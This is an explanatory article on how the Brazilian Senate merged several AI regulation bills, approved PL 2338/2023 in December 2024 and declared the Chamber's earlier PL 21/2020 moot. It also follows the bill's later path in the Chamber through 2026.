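The Senate archives many pending bills when a four-year legislature ends, but article 332 of its rules exempts those that came from the Chamber, as PL 21/2020 did. On 21 December 2022, the Senate recorded that the bill would continue into the next legislature.

### One file for all the AI bills

Senator Jorge Kajuru made the first request to join PL 21/2020 with Pacheco's new bill. On 13 July 2023, he asked the Senate to process PL 2338/2023, PL 5691/2019 and the three older bills together, according to the Senado Federal. Senator Carlos Portinho had asked to add PL 5691/2019 to the group a year earlier, but his request lapsed when the previous legislature ended.

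On 15 August 2023, the Senate created a temporary AI committee at Pacheco's request to examine the bills connected with the jurists' report and any new ones on the subject. The next day, the Senate President granted Kajuru's request and sent the committee six bills, including PL 21/2020 and PL 2338/2023. The same order ended Rodrigo Cunha's 2021 request for a science committee hearing, so no permanent Senate committee examined the Chamber's text.

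Senator Carlos Viana chaired the temporary committee, and Senator Marcos Pontes was vice-chair. On 23 August the committee made Eduardo Gomes its rapporteur. He already knew the subject from serving as rapporteur for PL 872/2021.

The committee held 14 public hearings, ten of them in two weeks in October and early November 2023. The first was about the jurists' report, and five of its authors spoke. A later one covered the principles-based approach, risk-based regulation and liability. None was specifically about PL 21/2020, and all four hearings in 2024 were officially meant to inform the committee's work on PL 2338/2023.

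Senators also focused their amendments on Pacheco's bill. By June 2024 they had submitted six to PL 2338/2023, while Gomes recorded none to PL 21/2020, which had been in the Senate for 28 months. Even Pontes, who wanted a shorter law, proposed a 22-article substitute for PL 2338/2023 instead of building on the Chamber's text.

The file grew to ten bills in February 2024. In June, Senator Chico Rodrigues had his two bills on advertising and criminal penalties separated from the rest, leaving eight.

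### Gomes's case for PL 2338/2023

Gomes delivered his first report on 7 June 2024. He called PL 2338/2023 the broadest of the bills because it combined general principles with specific rules. He described PL 21/2020 and four others as essentially principles-based and said that PL 2338/2023 generally covered them, though with some different choices. He therefore used Pacheco's bill as the basis for a substitute, added material from the others and recommended declaring those other bills moot.

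The breadth of PL 2338/2023 was a good reason to start from its text, but it did not justify shelving PL 21/2020, because Gomes could have proposed the same text as a substitute for the Chamber's bill.

When Gomes read the report to the committee on 18 June, two senators asked for more time to study it. In July, the committee postponed the discussion and vote at Senator Marcos Rogério's request. Gomes presented further revisions on 4 July, 28 November, 3 December and 5 December, by which time senators had submitted 198 amendments. Every version of the report recommended declaring PL 21/2020 moot.

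### How much of PL 21/2020 survived

Gomes found that the bills shared the principles of transparency, safety, human rights and freedom from discriminatory bias, and that all were meant to balance these with innovation and free enterprise. He was largely right about the principles, since PL 21/2020 had listed most of these aims.

However, he used the idea of coverage loosely, since he also counted PL 5051/2019 as covered despite rejecting its central rule that AI must always be auxiliary to human decisions. He argued that many systems are designed to work without supervision, such as those that adjust a camera's settings or protect an electrical network faster than a person could react.

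For PL 21/2020, the differences appear mainly in the operative rules.

| Subject | PL 21/2020 | Text approved in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| High-risk systems | Mentioned but not defined | Listed, with extra duties |
| Prohibited systems | None | Listed |
| Supervision | Sector bodies | Sector bodies and a central coordinator |
| Liability | Fault-based by default, strict toward consumers | Civil Code and consumer code |
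| Training on copyrighted works | Allowed if normal exploitation is unaffected | Stronger protection for authors |
| Sanctions | None | Administrative penalties |

**Supervision.** Gomes kept the sector regulators and proposed a National System for AI Regulation and Governance to strengthen their powers and coordinate them with a central authority. The data protection authority would supervise the system, which would also include self-regulatory bodies and specialists, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The central authority would deal with economic activities that have no regulator of their own, filling a gap the Chamber's bill left for uses such as software that ranks job applicants.

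PL 21/2020 had also discouraged new AI rules, whereas Gomes let the central authority update the list of high-risk systems. Viana had proposed removing this power, but Gomes thought the technology changed too quickly for Congress to keep the list current.

On liability, the Senate's text ended up closer to the Chamber's than to the jurists' draft. Gomes removed the jurists' rules on strict liability and presumed fault, leaving compensation to the Civil Code and the consumer code, which he said had already proved adequate. The approved text kept that change.

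The consumer whose bank mistakenly refuses her a loan could still rely on strict liability, but the job applicant whom screening software mistakenly rejects would lose the protection the jurists had offered her. Her claim would normally depend on fault, unless a court decided that the employer's activity was inherently risky and applied the Civil Code's strict liability rule. Her position would have been much the same under PL 21/2020. The main difference is that the Chamber's guideline on reasonable efforts could have helped the employer.

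**Copyright.** The Senate reversed the Chamber's permissive approach to copyright in AI training. In the final debate, transcribed in the Senado Federal's *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2024), Senator Humberto Costa compared creative work to any other input that a business must pay for. Senator Eduardo Girão objected that the bill's copyright rules were the most restrictive of any AI framework and would make training systems in Brazil impractical. Gomes rejected six late amendments that would have changed or deleted the rules.

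The approved text was still less strict than the jurists' draft. Gomes told the Senate that he had reduced the general rights of affected people and reserved the more extensive ones for high-risk systems. A company's preliminary risk assessment became good practice instead of an obligation. The list of high-risk systems no longer included internet applications. Costa regretted this omission because he wanted the law to cover social networks. Senator Izalci Lucas said that removing several contested points had made an agreement possible.

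These concessions addressed some of the objections that supporters of a light-touch law had raised since 2021. But PL 2338/2023 kept its prohibitions, duties for high-risk systems and penalties, so it did not become a principles-based bill.

### The votes of 5 and 10 December 2024

The temporary committee approved Gomes's report on 5 December and asked the full Senate to treat the bill as urgent. Senators agreed the same day but postponed the vote on the bill until 10 December. Pacheco later said he had allowed the delay because several senators, including Girão, wanted more time to study the text.

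Senators submitted 45 more amendments before the vote, 30 of them from Esperidião Amin, who later withdrew 14 of his. One of Amin's remaining proposals would have deleted the chapter on the rights of affected people. Another was a 16-article substitute with definitions, principles and rules on duties and liability. Of the final-stage proposals, it came closest to a short law like PL 21/2020, though it was an amendment to Pacheco's bill. Gomes rejected the substitute because he believed the committee's many changes had already balanced rights and innovation.

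On 10 December, Girão asked for another debate before the vote. Kajuru and Styvenson Valentim, whose bill was the oldest in the file, also signed the request. Girão proposed speakers from 11 business organizations, including software, data center and agricultural associations. He suggested holding the debate the following Monday and voting on Tuesday.

Pacheco refused, pointing to the jurists' 12 hearings, the committee's 14 and a debate in the full Senate on 11 June. The number of hearings supports his view that the subject was ready for a decision. But Girão objected specifically to having only a few days to study the final report, and earlier hearings could not have covered changes that Gomes made in December.

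Gomes recommended rejecting all 31 remaining amendments. Party leaders had asked for separate votes on three of them, which concerned copyright, child protection and the powers of the new regulatory system. They withdrew the requests as part of an agreement to pass the text and continue the discussion in the Chamber.

Amin, who compared the regulatory system to Orwell's Big Brother, argued that only the President could propose creating such a body. As part of the agreement, Gomes therefore changed article 44 to merely authorize the executive to establish the system. If the government did nothing, the sector regulators could be left without a working coordinator, which would resemble the arrangement in PL 21/2020.

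The Senate approved the text by a symbolic vote, in which those in favor stay as they are and nobody counts individual votes. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* named Hamilton Mourão, Cleitinho and Girão as opponents. Shortly afterward, Magno Malta asked the Senate to record his opposition because he distrusted the new regulatory system. Neither Girão nor Malta asked the Senate to approve PL 21/2020 instead.

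Senator Weverton, who was presiding in Pacheco's place, then declared PL 21/2020 and six other bills moot and sent them to the archive:

- PL 5051/2019 and PL 5691/2019, Valentim's two bills;
- PL 872/2021, on ethical principles for AI;
- PL 3592/2023, on the use of dead people's images and voices;
- PL 210/2024, another set of general principles;
- PL 266/2024, on AI in medicine, law and the courts.

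The archive received the file of PL 21/2020 at 9:50 that evening.

### Whether the text could return

PL 21/2020 became moot rather than being rejected. Under article 334 of the Senate's rules, a proposal becomes moot when it is no longer timely or when the full Senate has already settled the matter in another decision. The second ground applied to PL 21/2020 because the Senate had approved PL 2338/2023.

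Under Article 67 of the Constitution, the subject of a rejected bill can reappear in a new bill in the same annual session only if an absolute majority of either house proposes it. Because the Senate did not reject PL 21/2020, a single deputy or senator could file the same ten articles again under a new number.

The Chamber's 2021 vote would not count for the new bill, however, which would have to pass both houses from the beginning. The Chamber would probably process it together with PL 2338/2023. Amending Pacheco's bill in the Chamber would be a more practical way to revive the old approach. Deputies could even replace it with a short text of principles, but the Senate would then decide whether to accept the change.

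### Which house has the last word

If the Senate had amended PL 21/2020, the bill would have gone back to the Chamber for a final decision. The Senate has the final decision on PL 2338/2023 and can accept the Chamber's amendments or restore its own wording, but it cannot write a completely new text at that stage.

Just before taking up the AI bill that evening, senators amended and approved PL 327/2021, an energy transition bill from the Chamber, and Pacheco announced that it would return there. PL 21/2020 would have followed the same route if the Senate had amended it.

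The Senate chose PL 2338/2023 even though Article 260 of its rules gives a bill from the Chamber precedence over a Senate bill when the two are in the same file. PL 21/2020 was the only Chamber bill in the group, yet the agenda for 10 December listed PL 2338/2023 as the main item and the others as joined to it. Senators could still choose PL 2338/2023, because precedence does not oblige them to approve the leading bill. But Gomes's June report justified the choice only by the breadth of the text and did not discuss precedence.

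Several senators valued the chance to see the bill again. Gomes assured opponents that withdrawing their requests for separate votes would do no harm, because the Chamber would improve the text and the Senate would discuss it again in the first half of 2025. Viana and Weverton also expected the bill to return. They assumed that deputies would amend it, since a bill the Chamber approved without changes would go straight to the President.

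These remarks show that having the last word helped the Senate reach an agreement in December 2024, but they do not prove that Pacheco filed a separate bill in May 2023 to gain the last word for the Senate. Gomes's report does not give that reason either, so the evidence for this motive is circumstantial.

In return, the Senate gave up control over timing. A substitute for PL 21/2020 would have left deputies to choose between two finished texts, but with PL 2338/2023 they could hold their own hearings and write their own version. PL 21/2020 would stay archived even if they rejected the new bill.

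### The Chamber since 2025

After the vote, Gomes thanked Eduardo Bismarck and Luísa Canziani and said that deputies were now responsible for improving the text. In May 2025, Canziani, who had been the rapporteur of PL 21/2020, became chair of the Chamber's special committee on its replacement, PL 2338/2023. Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro became the committee's rapporteur.

The bill did not return to the Senate in the first half of 2025, as Gomes had hoped it would. By October 2026, the Chamber had attached 37 other bills to it and postponed the vote until after that month's elections. By then, 22 months had passed since the Senate approved the bill, longer than the temporary committee had taken to examine all the AI bills.

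The attached bills put Ribeiro in a position similar to Gomes's earlier one. He can take ideas from them, and the Chamber can archive the rest when it decides on the main bill. Any provisions he adds from them would need the Senate's approval.

If deputies have not voted on the bill when the current legislature ends on 31 January 2027, the newly elected Chamber will take it over. The Chamber's rules exempt Senate bills from archiving at the end of a legislature, much as the Senate's rules protected PL 21/2020 in 2022.
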